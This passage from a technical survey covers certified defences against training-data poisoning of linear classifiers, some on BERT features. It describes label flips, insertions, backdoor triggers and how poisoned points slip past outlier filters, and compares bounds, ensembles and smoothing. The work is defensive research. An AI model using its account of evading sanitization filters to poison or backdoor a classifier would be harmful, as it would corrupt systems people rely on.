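The counts so far assume that retraining minimises a known objective. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It considers an attacker who can flip training labels, wants one test item to receive a particular label, and knows only that the victim will use a linear classifier. It defines robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the item the attacker's label. This equals the smallest number of errors on the original training labels made by any linear classifier that gives the item that label.

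Deciding whether this number is below a threshold is NP-complete, so an algorithm that always answers in polynomial time exists only if P = NP. The proof turns vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a label-flipping problem. A vertex cover of a network is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. Each node becomes a training point labelled −1, with a 1 in its own position. Each link becomes a point labelled +1, with a 1 in the positions of its two nodes and in one extra position. The test item has a 1 only in the extra position, and the attacker wants it labelled −1. Because the classifier has no intercept, this requires the extra coefficient to be negative. A link's point can then stay positive only if at least one of its nodes has a positive coefficient, which requires flipping that node's label. The attack with the fewest flips therefore flips the labels of the nodes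 in a smallest vertex cover.

The printed argument leaves out the intercept, which the paper's classifiers are allowed to have. If every coefficient is 5 and the intercept is −10, nodes score −5, links score 5 and the test item scores −5, so the attacker succeeds without flipping anything. The theorem still holds after a small repair, which is to add as many all-zero points labelled +1 as there are nodes. The intercept then can't be negative unless the attacker flips all of these points, which never takes fewer flips than flipping a vertex cover.

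Since the exact number is out of reach for large data sets, Gupta and colleagues compute limits on both sides:

- For the lower limit, they split the training set into small parts, solve each part exactly as an integer program, and add up the results. Any classifier's errors are spread over the parts, and it makes at least the minimum number in each.
- For the upper limit, they add more copies of the test item, with the attacker's label, than there are training points. They then train a classifier and count its errors on the original data.

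The tests covered 15 data sets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training points. The table shows averages over the test items, and its last column shows how often a classifier trained after the flips actually gave the item the attacker's label.

| Data set | Training points | Features | Lower limit | Upper limit | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (4 or 0) | 1,404 | 16 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
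| Film reviews, word counts | 6,920 | 300 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 18 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Essay scores, word counts | 11,678 | 300 | 0 | 496 | 21% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 41 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The gap between the lower and upper limits is very large. Only four of the 15 data sets had an average lower limit above one flip. The splitting is probably the cause, because a part with fewer points than features can usually be fitted perfectly whatever its labels, and then it adds nothing to the lower limit. The lower limit also varied widely between items, which the averages don't show. On the census data, it was zero for most items but above 500 for 5% of them.

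Even an exact robustness value would not tell us how many label flips are needed to change a regularised classifier's prediction, because such a classifier need not fit every label. In the example with 75 positive and 25 negative points at x = 1 and no intercept, the robustness against labelling a positive x as −1 is 75, because all the positive labels must be flipped before a classifier that predicts −1 can fit the data. But logistic regression changes its prediction after 26 flips. Robustness can also underestimate the number of flips needed, because some classifier may fit the flipped labels and misclassify the item, but training may choose a different one. This is probably why so few attacks succeeded on the digits.

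The film reviews show how large the difference can be. Gupta and colleagues compared their tool with an earlier method that uses influence estimates to pick labels to flip for a known classifier. The earlier method chose 67 labels on average, under 1% of the data, and the retrained classifier gave the attacker's label 61% of the time. The survival count is the more relevant guarantee for someone who knows the loss and λ, even though it is conservative.

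### How few dropped points overturn a regression

Economists have asked a form of the same question, whether a handful of observations could be responsible for a study's conclusion. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the small set of observations whose removal changes a result most. They estimate each observation's influence, drop those with the largest influence in the chosen direction, and rerun the analysis. If the conclusion changes, that is proof that it was fragile. Checking every set of four observations out of 400 would instead take over a billion runs, or 33 years at one second each.

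In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing a single household out of 16,500 reversed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. In the Oregon Medicaid experiment, removing under 1% of the sample reversed the sign of some health effects. Other results held up after the removal of 5% or even 10%.

A precise estimate can be fragile in this sense, because a larger sample improves precision but not this kind of robustness. The standard error is the noise in the data divided by √n, while dropping a fixed share of the observations moves the estimate by a fixed multiple of the noise. In a sample of a million, an effect ten standard errors from zero is only a hundredth of the noise. If the influences are normally distributed, dropping the most influential 0.33% of the observations is enough to cancel it.

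The influence method cannot prove that a result is robust, because observations can be influential together without being influential separately. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) give an algorithm for least-squares regression that is exact if fractions of an observation may be removed. With n observations and d features, its running time grows as n to a power of order d³. They also show that, under a standard complexity assumption, the exponent for any exact algorithm must grow at least in proportion to d. Their approximate algorithms are practical for a few features. On regressions of Boston house prices on pairs of features, these algorithms narrowed the answer to within a factor of two in most cases. Some conclusions would hold even after losing half the data, while others were fragile despite appearing stable under the influence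 method. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) adds nearly linear-time algorithms for special cases, such as a single yes-or-no treatment variable.

Rubinstein and Hopkins made certificates possible with hundreds of features. They split the effect of a removal into two parts. One is the sum of separate influences, whose worst case comes from sorting. The other is a correction for the change in curvature, which they limit with three applications of the refined sum described above. A variant of the algorithm handles categories such as country or year, where removing a whole category would otherwise make the correction infinite. The table gives some of their results for reversing the sign of a study's main estimate:

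| Regression | Observations | Removals that reverse the sign | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night lights and reported growth | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, most fragile case | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, most robust case | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon health insurance, total days in good health | 21,881 | 72 | 21 |

The limits are usually within a factor of about four of each other, and for one regression they are equal. The computations took between four seconds and ten minutes but used up to 52 gigabytes of memory.

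Researchers disagree about whether such fragility should worry anyone. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, prove that least squares is robust to any k removals when k is much smaller than n, provided that the observations are independent, have no heavy tails and don't have nearly redundant features. They trace the fragile cash-transfer results to extreme responses, some more than 20 standard deviations from the mean, and the night-lights result to clusters of related observations from a few countries and years. Broderick and colleagues had argued that fragility can arise without outliers or a wrong model. The two claims are compatible, because the proof doesn't cover removing a fixed share of the data, and Azar and colleagues also find that least squares is not robust to that. But their diagnosis matters for these studies. Reversing the cash-transfer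 results took two to six times as many removals with the Huber loss, whose slope is limited, as with least squares.

The loss in logistic regression already has a bounded slope, so a very wrong label can do no more damage than a flipped one. The influence search of Broderick and colleagues works for logistic regression without changes, since it covers any estimator that minimises a smooth loss. A certificate is harder to obtain because the curvature of the loss now depends on the coefficients. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved error rates for the worst k removals, but these do not provide a certificate because they assume normally distributed features and give no way to find those k points in a given data set.

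The survival count can nevertheless borrow the main advantage of these audits, which is that they use the curvature of the data instead of λ. As with a known change, we can replace λ with a lower limit m on the curvature within a distance r of w_old. Replacing k points lowers μ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average loss Hessian at w_old, by at most k/(4n). For logistic regression on feature vectors of length at most 1, we can therefore take

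m = λ + e^(−r)·(μ − k/(4n)),

as long as the bracket is not negative. If 2k/(nm) is less than r, it limits the change in the coefficients for every choice of k replacements.

With 10,000 points, five features, λ = 0.001 and μ = 0.02, the count based on λ alone is one replacement for the earlier item of length 1 with a score of 0.4. Setting r = 0.4 raises the count to 27. As before, the gain is small when there are many features.

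## What the bounds guarantee against data poisoning

A survival count limits how much k altered training points can affect a prediction. Using it against an attacker also requires deciding what the attacker can change, which data to trust, and how training would have gone without the attack. With strong regularisation, the guarantee can cover changes to a few per cent of the training data, but at common default settings it covers almost none. Several other certified defences do better at those settings, usually by changing the training method.

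### What the attacker can change

Poisoning attacks differ in which data they reach:

- Insertion: the attacker adds points, for example by posting fake reviews. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study this case because systems collect new data constantly, whereas altering stored records requires breaking into the system first.
- Replacement: the attacker swaps existing points for arbitrary new ones.
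- Label flips: the attacker changes labels and leaves the features alone.
- Triggers: the attacker poisons the training data and later also alters the item to be classified, usually by adding a pattern. This is a backdoor attack.

Some attackers can only shift feature values slightly. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies models against both these shifts and arbitrary insertions.

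The ball bound covers any of these changes to the training data if we know exactly which points changed and how. Otherwise we need a worst-case bound:

| Attack on up to k points | Bound to use | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Removal bound, read backwards | The training set as it stands |
| Replacement | Replacement bound | R, the greatest length of a feature vector |
| Label flips | Flip bound | Lengths of the feature vectors |
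| Small feature shifts | Shift bound (below) | R and the greatest shift |
| Trigger | Bound for the poisoned points, plus an allowance for the altered item | Greatest length of the trigger |

The replacement bound also holds for small shifts, but it is wasteful. If the attacker can move a feature vector by at most δ, its logistic gradient at w_old changes by at most δ(1 + R‖w_old‖/4). The coefficients then move by at most

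kδ(1 + R‖w_old‖/4)/(λn).

With δ = 0.1, R = 1 and ‖w_old‖ = 1, each shifted point adds 0.125 to the bound before division by λn, compared with 1.46 for a replaced point.

For a trigger, suppose that poisoning moves the coefficients by at most r, and that the attacker can change an item x by a vector of length at most τ. The score then differs from xᵀw_old by at most

r(‖x‖ + τ) + τ‖w_old‖.

The last term is the damage the trigger could do to the unpoisoned classifier. In the earlier example with 10,000 points, λ = 0.1 and a score of 0.4, the logistic regression withstood 273 replacements. A trigger of length 0.1 lowers this to 186, and one of length 0.4 lowers it to zero. This term can dominate in practice too. In an experiment on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) found that their certified accuracy fell below 50% once each input value could change by 0.009, even with no poisoned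 training data.

### Checking a batch before accepting it

The ball bound works well for checking new data on arrival. Suppose we trust the current training set and a supplier delivers 50 records. We add up the records' contributions at w_old and divide by the new number of points to get g. If the resulting limits on the scores we care about are acceptable, we can add the batch. The bound holds for exactly these 50 records, whether or not the supplier is honest.

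Coordinated records usually produce a much longer g than ordinary records, whose contributions partly cancel. A long g doesn't prove an attack, though, because the contributions from a batch of genuine messages about a new kind of spam would also point in a similar direction.

An attacker could get past a fixed tolerance by sending many small batches. To prevent this, we can compute all contributions at the same reference coefficients and keep a running total, so the bound covers every batch accepted so far. If we retrain and move the reference, we have to add the distances instead.

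This check guarantees nothing about points already in the training set. If some of them are poisoned, w_old was itself trained on poisoned data, and a harmless batch still yields a narrow ball around a corrupted classifier.

### Reading the removal bound backwards

We can use the removal bound for data that may already contain poison. Suppose an attacker inserted at most k of the N training points, and call the model we would get by training on the remaining points the clean model. The removal bound holds for every choice of up to k points, so we don't need to know which ones the attacker inserted. The distance between the trained model and the clean model is at most the sum of the k largest contribution lengths divided by λ(N − k). This needs no assumption about R, because the attacker's points are in the training set and we can measure their contributions.

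For logistic regression with N = 10,000, λ = 0.1, feature vectors of length at most 1 and ‖w_old‖ = 1, no contribution is longer than 0.83. If at most 100 points are poisoned, the clean coefficients are within 0.084 of the trained ones. The removal count of 459 for the earlier item with a score of 0.4 now means that the clean model would give that item the same label even if 459 points were poisoned.

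By the same bound, if removing one point would move the coefficients by r, its contribution must have length at least rλ(N − 1). Sorting the contributions by length therefore brings any single influential point to the top of the list. A coordinated group is harder to find because each member's contribution can have an ordinary length.

The bound for label flips also works in reverse, from the altered data back to the original, because undoing a flip changes the gradient sum by a vector of the same length. For replacements, we also have to assume that the original points had feature vectors of length at most R, because we can no longer measure them.

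The value of k has to come from outside the data. A company might know that 200 records came from an unverified source, or limit each account to ten records. But Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an attacker can inject data by creating an account, so a limit per account does little if an attacker can open many accounts. If the true number of poisoned points exceeds k, the certificate no longer applies, and the calculation can't detect this.

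Closeness to the clean model also doesn't make a classifier accurate. The clean model may mislabel an item, in which case the certificate shows only that poisoning did not cause the error. The plots in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) include an extreme case, a constant classifier, which is infinitely robust because it ignores the data. A more informative measure is certified accuracy, the share of test items whose labels are both correct and certified. Measuring it requires a test set that the attacker couldn't alter.

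### Conditions that void a certificate

The worst-case bounds assume that at most k points differ between the actual training run and the hypothetical clean one. Many ordinary pipelines violate this assumption. As with the ball bound, every point counts as altered if retraining recomputes the scaling of the features. Learning the features or selecting a vocabulary from the training set has the same effect, and so do class weights, because they depend on the label counts. Scaling each feature vector to length 1 is safe because the result depends only on that record. The bounds can also be used with data augmentation, which generates several training points from each record, but k must then count the generated points.

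Automatic outlier removal is more dangerous. If the filter depends on the training data, inserting ten points may cause it to discard fifty clean ones, so the poisoned and clean runs train on sets that differ by sixty points.

Poisoned data can also affect the choice of λ. If cross-validation on clean data would have chosen a different value, the clean model may be far from the trained one. With ‖w_old‖ = 1, halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 can increase the distance bound by as much as 1, the full length of the coefficient vector. The simplest solution is to choose λ on trusted data. Alternatively, we can compute the certificate for every candidate λ and accept an item's label only if all the candidates certify it, so that the label holds whichever value clean validation would have picked.

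The condition that λ stays fixed also applies to published certificates. Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ using an estimate of the noise in the training labels, and label flips can change that estimate. Strictly, their certificates hold only if the classifier is retrained with the same λ.

If the solver stops early, the distance bound must allow for error in both the actual run and the run on clean data, which would also have stopped early. If both runs stop once the gradient's norm is at most ε, the bound needs an extra allowance of about ε/λ for each.

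With a fixed number of gradient-descent steps, we can avoid this allowance. Start both runs at the same coefficients and let each step use all the data, with a step size α of at most 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant. Strong convexity brings the two runs closer together by a factor of 1 − αλ at every step, while k replacements push them apart by at most 2αkR/n (for logistic regression). After T steps the distance is therefore at most

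(1 − (1 − αλ)ᵀ) · 2kR/(λn),

where the superscript T is the number of steps. This never exceeds the replacement bound, and can be much smaller. With 10,000 points, ten replacements, R = 1, λ = 0.001 and α = 1, the replacement bound is 2. After 100 steps the distance is at most 0.19.

Nonconvex models, such as neural networks with hidden layers, have no comparable guarantee. Their training loss may have many local minima, so a small gradient doesn't show that the best one is near. Steinhardt and colleagues note that an attacker could even try to steer training into a bad local minimum.

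### Linear classifiers on fixed features

These conditions are easiest to meet when a fixed, pretrained network converts each item into a feature vector and we train only a linear classifier, often called a linear head, on the new data. A poisoned record then changes only its own feature vector, and we can scale the vectors to length 1, penalise the intercept and minimise a convex objective to high precision.

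This is a realistic setting. A 2025 study of label flips by Gupta and colleagues included five text data sets on which linear classifiers used 768 features from the language model BERT. Their lower limits on the number of flips, which must hold for any training method, averaged less than one on four of these sets and 560 on the fifth. Computing them took up to four minutes per item on average, whereas someone who knows the loss and λ could compute the survival count in a fraction of a second.

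The coefficient bound does not apply when several layers of a network are trainable, even if the others are fixed, because the training objective is then not convex. Sosnin and colleagues (2024), for example, adapted a steering model for self-driving cars by retraining its fully connected layers on new video while keeping the convolutional layers fixed. The bound would apply if they retrained only the last layer with an L2 penalty.

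The guarantee also takes the pretrained network as given. If an attacker poisoned the network's training data, the features may be corrupted. Triggers are a particular concern, because a barely visible change to an image may move its feature vector a long way. With vectors of length 1, the only limit on this movement available without studying the network is τ = 2. Certifying anything at that limit requires a score above 2‖w_old‖, which no item of length 1 can have.

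### Outlier removal with a certified loss

Steinhardt and colleagues developed one of the first certified defences, for a defender who discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier. They limit the average loss after an attack instead of certifying single predictions. If the attacker adds εn points to n clean ones, then for any coefficients w the training loss after poisoning is at most

(average loss of w on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of w on any point that passes the filter).

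Training would reach a combined loss no higher than that of w, so every choice of w gives an upper limit. The algorithm searches for the lowest one. At each step it finds the most damaging point that passes the filter and adjusts w in response. The points it finds also form an attack, so the user can see the gap between the best attack found and the limit. For an SVM, each step requires solving two quadratic programs.

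The limit holds only approximately for test loss, and only if the test loss is close to the training loss on clean data and the filter keeps the clean points that matter to the classifier.

They tested SVMs on handwritten 1s and 7s, and on photographs of dogs and fish represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. The filter discarded points too far from the true average of their class. With 30% poison added, the certified upper bounds on test error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs, and no attack they tried raised test error above 4%. The coefficient bound would be useless with this much poison. For logistic regression with λ = 0.1 and the limits used earlier, it would be about 2.5 times the length of the coefficient vector.

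Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, apparently because the many irrelevant words give an attacker more ways to get past the filter.

These filters used class averages from clean data, which a real defender wouldn't have. When the averages came from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on digits to 40%. The attacker's points shifted the averages, which changed what counted as an outlier and let more extreme poison through. The certificate also has to be computed on clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing defences during design. The removal bound can be computed on the suspect data set itself. Later attacks further weakened the case for relying on filters, as the title of *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) indicates.

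### Random labels and exact counts

Rosenfeld and colleagues made predictions robust to label flips by adding noise to the labels. Imagine training a classifier many times, each time flipping every label with probability q, and taking a majority vote. A few more flips by an attacker barely change the distribution of the noisy labels. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, the prediction survives r flips as long as

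r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q)·log(q/(1 − q))).

This formula requires extremely lopsided votes. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.99, it certifies no flips. With q = 0.0001, certifying 23 flips requires the losing label's share to be below roughly 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Sampling cannot establish a share that small, so Rosenfeld and colleagues compute a bound on p directly. They use least-squares classifiers, which score an item by a weighted sum of the training labels, and apply a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that such a sum falls far from its mean. The certificate is therefore deterministic and needs no repeated training. The computation per item grows linearly with the number of training points.

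On the dog and fish photographs, with 1,800 training images and features from a network that had never seen either animal, the method certified 81.3% of test items as correct despite any 23 label flips. With an ordinary classifier on fixed features, an attacker could change more than 99% of predictions with at most 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. The noise can reduce accuracy. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the smoothed classifier was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

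For least squares with fixed features and λ, we can compute the exact number of label flips needed to change an item's prediction, without any noise. The item's score is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights don't depend on the labels, so the effect of each flip is known and the effects add up. We find the minimum by sorting the flips by how far they push the score towards the other label, then counting how many it takes to cross the threshold. This count avoids the looseness of the coefficient bound, so a least-squares head is worth considering if label flips are the only concern. The count doesn't cover inserted points, because those change the weights.

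### Voting over separate parts of the data

Partition ensembles defend against inserted points as well as flipped labels. Levine and Feizi introduced this defence, which splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. One flipped label can change at most one vote. If 700 classifiers vote for the winner and 200 for the runner-up, up to 249 flips cannot change the prediction, or up to 250 if a tie goes to the original winner. An inserted point can also change at most one vote, provided that each point is assigned to a part based only on the point itself.

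The certificate doesn't depend on λ, R or even convexity, but the defender must train and store many models, each on a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi used as many as 3,000 for handwritten digits. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refined the method. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues still describe partition ensembles as the state of the art against general poisoning.

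Mohgaonkar and colleagues seem to have done the strongest work on label flips so far. The original certificate assumes that a single flip is enough to change a classifier's vote. They instead compute how many flips each vote takes to change, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the majority. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the winner. An attacker has to change four votes to overturn the result, so the original certificate covers three flips. If each vote for the winner takes 40 flips to change, the attacker needs 160 flips, and the prediction survives 159.

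Finding the attack that needs the fewest label flips is a knapsack problem, and solving it for each class takes time roughly proportional to the square of the number of classifiers. The count for each classifier comes from a new exact certificate for very wide neural networks, which behave like linear models with a particular set of features. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using exact counts certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test item than using 1,000 parts with the original certificate. Earlier work had suggested that strong guarantees require a very large number of parts.

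The coefficient bound could supply these counts for linear classifiers, because the certificate stays valid if the number of flips needed is underestimated. Whether this helps depends on λ. The next table shows the certified number of flips for logistic regression on 10,000 points with feature vectors of length 1. It assumes that ties go to the winner and that every classifier gives the item a score of 0.4, which makes the vote unanimous.

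| Method | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, coefficient bound | 399 | 3 |
| Ten parts, one flip per vote | 5 | 5 |
| Ten parts, coefficient bound for each | 239 | 5 |
| 100 parts, one flip per vote | 50 | 50 |
| 100 parts, coefficient bound for each | 203 | 50 |

Splitting the data weakens the guarantee when regularisation is strong, and almost all of the guarantee comes from the vote when regularisation is weak. The assumption of a unanimous vote favours the ensembles, especially with 100 parts, because classifiers trained on 100 points each will often disagree.

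### Following the attack through training

Two further approaches track the attacker's influence through training. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) keep a lower and an upper limit for every model parameter, and update both at each step of gradient descent to allow for every permitted attack. Their method works for neural networks and covers all the attacks listed above. The training method stays the same, except that arbitrary insertions require a cap on each point's gradient. The computation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

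The limits can widen quickly, even for a convex problem. Suppose there is one coefficient and the objective has curvature h. A gradient step of size α multiplies the true distance between two runs by 1 − αh. The interval method subtracts the largest possible gradient from the lower limit and the smallest from the upper one, which multiplies the width by 1 + αh. With αh = 0.1, the true distance after 50 steps is 0.5% of its starting value, while the interval is 117 times as wide. The method therefore works best with few passes through the data and large batches. It also assumes that the data arrive in the same order with and without the attack, and it counts poisoned points per batch instead of over the whole data set.

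On handwritten digits reduced to 32 features, the method gave stronger guarantees against label flips than randomised smoothing only when there were few flips, and it never beat an ensemble of 3,000 models. It did better when adapting a pretrained classifier to a new kind of retinal scan. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original classifier's accuracy as long as no more than about 600 of the 6,000 labels in each batch could be wrong.

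*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the same approach to deleted records and privacy. It also replaces the intervals with mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. These programs can represent dependencies between the parameters, so the bounds are tighter, but solving them can take exponential time.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained SVM in a mixed-integer program, using the conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy instead of the training steps. Binary variables indicate which dual variables are at the ends of their permitted range. The program searches for the small feature shifts, including shifts to the test item itself, that do the most damage to one prediction.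 It uses limits on the similarity between points instead of the exact shifts, so its certificates are valid but not always exact. The solving time grows with the number of labelled points, so Gosch and colleagues apply the method to very wide networks on graphs, where few nodes have labels.

Sabanayagam and colleagues followed in 2025 with an exact version for label flips. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, it is practical only for training sets of up to a few hundred points.

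*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the entire training run as one mixed-integer program and tests this method on linear models with 80 to 320 training points. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only for five or fewer label flips. With more flips it still gave a valid bound, whereas earlier interval methods certified nothing in these experiments. For now, such exact programs are therefore most useful for measuring how loose faster bounds are.

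### The case for and against the coefficient bound

Computing the coefficient bound takes one pass through the training data and then one score per item. The bound involves no randomness, requires no change to training and covers inserted points, including those already in the data. None of the other defences has all of these advantages for a large data set. Partition ensembles come closest, but they require many models and a different classifier.

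The main objection to the bound is that it is very loose when regularisation is weak. Both LIBLINEAR and scikit-learn set C = 1 by default, which means λn = 1. With feature vectors of length 1, the bound certifies a prediction against one label flip only if its score is above 1, and against one replacement only if its score is above 2 (a predicted probability of 88%). More training data doesn't help, because λ falls as n grows.

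Practitioners can tighten the bound by choosing a stronger penalty than the default, which may reduce accuracy only slightly when pretrained features already separate the classes well. Training for a fixed number of gradient steps also tightens the bound, as does using the curvature of the data, though curvature helps little in this setting. With 768-dimensional feature vectors of length 1, 10,000 points and C = 1, it could improve the bound by a factor of at most about four, and probably much less because such features tend to be correlated.

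The dependence on R is partly the same objection, because rescaling the features is equivalent to changing λ, so the guarantee depends on λ/R². With feature vectors of length up to 30, λ = 0.1 gives roughly the same guarantee as λ = 0.0001 with vectors of length 1. A single unusually long vector can therefore make a worst-case bound for replacements too loose to be useful. Scaling every vector to length 1 solves this, but discards any information in the lengths. The problem is smaller for insertions, because the removal bound uses measured contributions.

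The most serious objection to these bounds is that they do not change training, so the classifier stays as fragile as it was, however tight the bound is. On the dog and fish photographs, an attacker could change almost all of the ordinary classifier's predictions with 23 flips, so no valid certificate for that classifier could cover 23 flips for more than 1% of the items. Smoothing certified far more because it produced a different classifier. Stronger regularisation also does this and may be a simpler way to gain robustness, but there seems to be no published comparison of how much accuracy each approach loses for the same guarantee.
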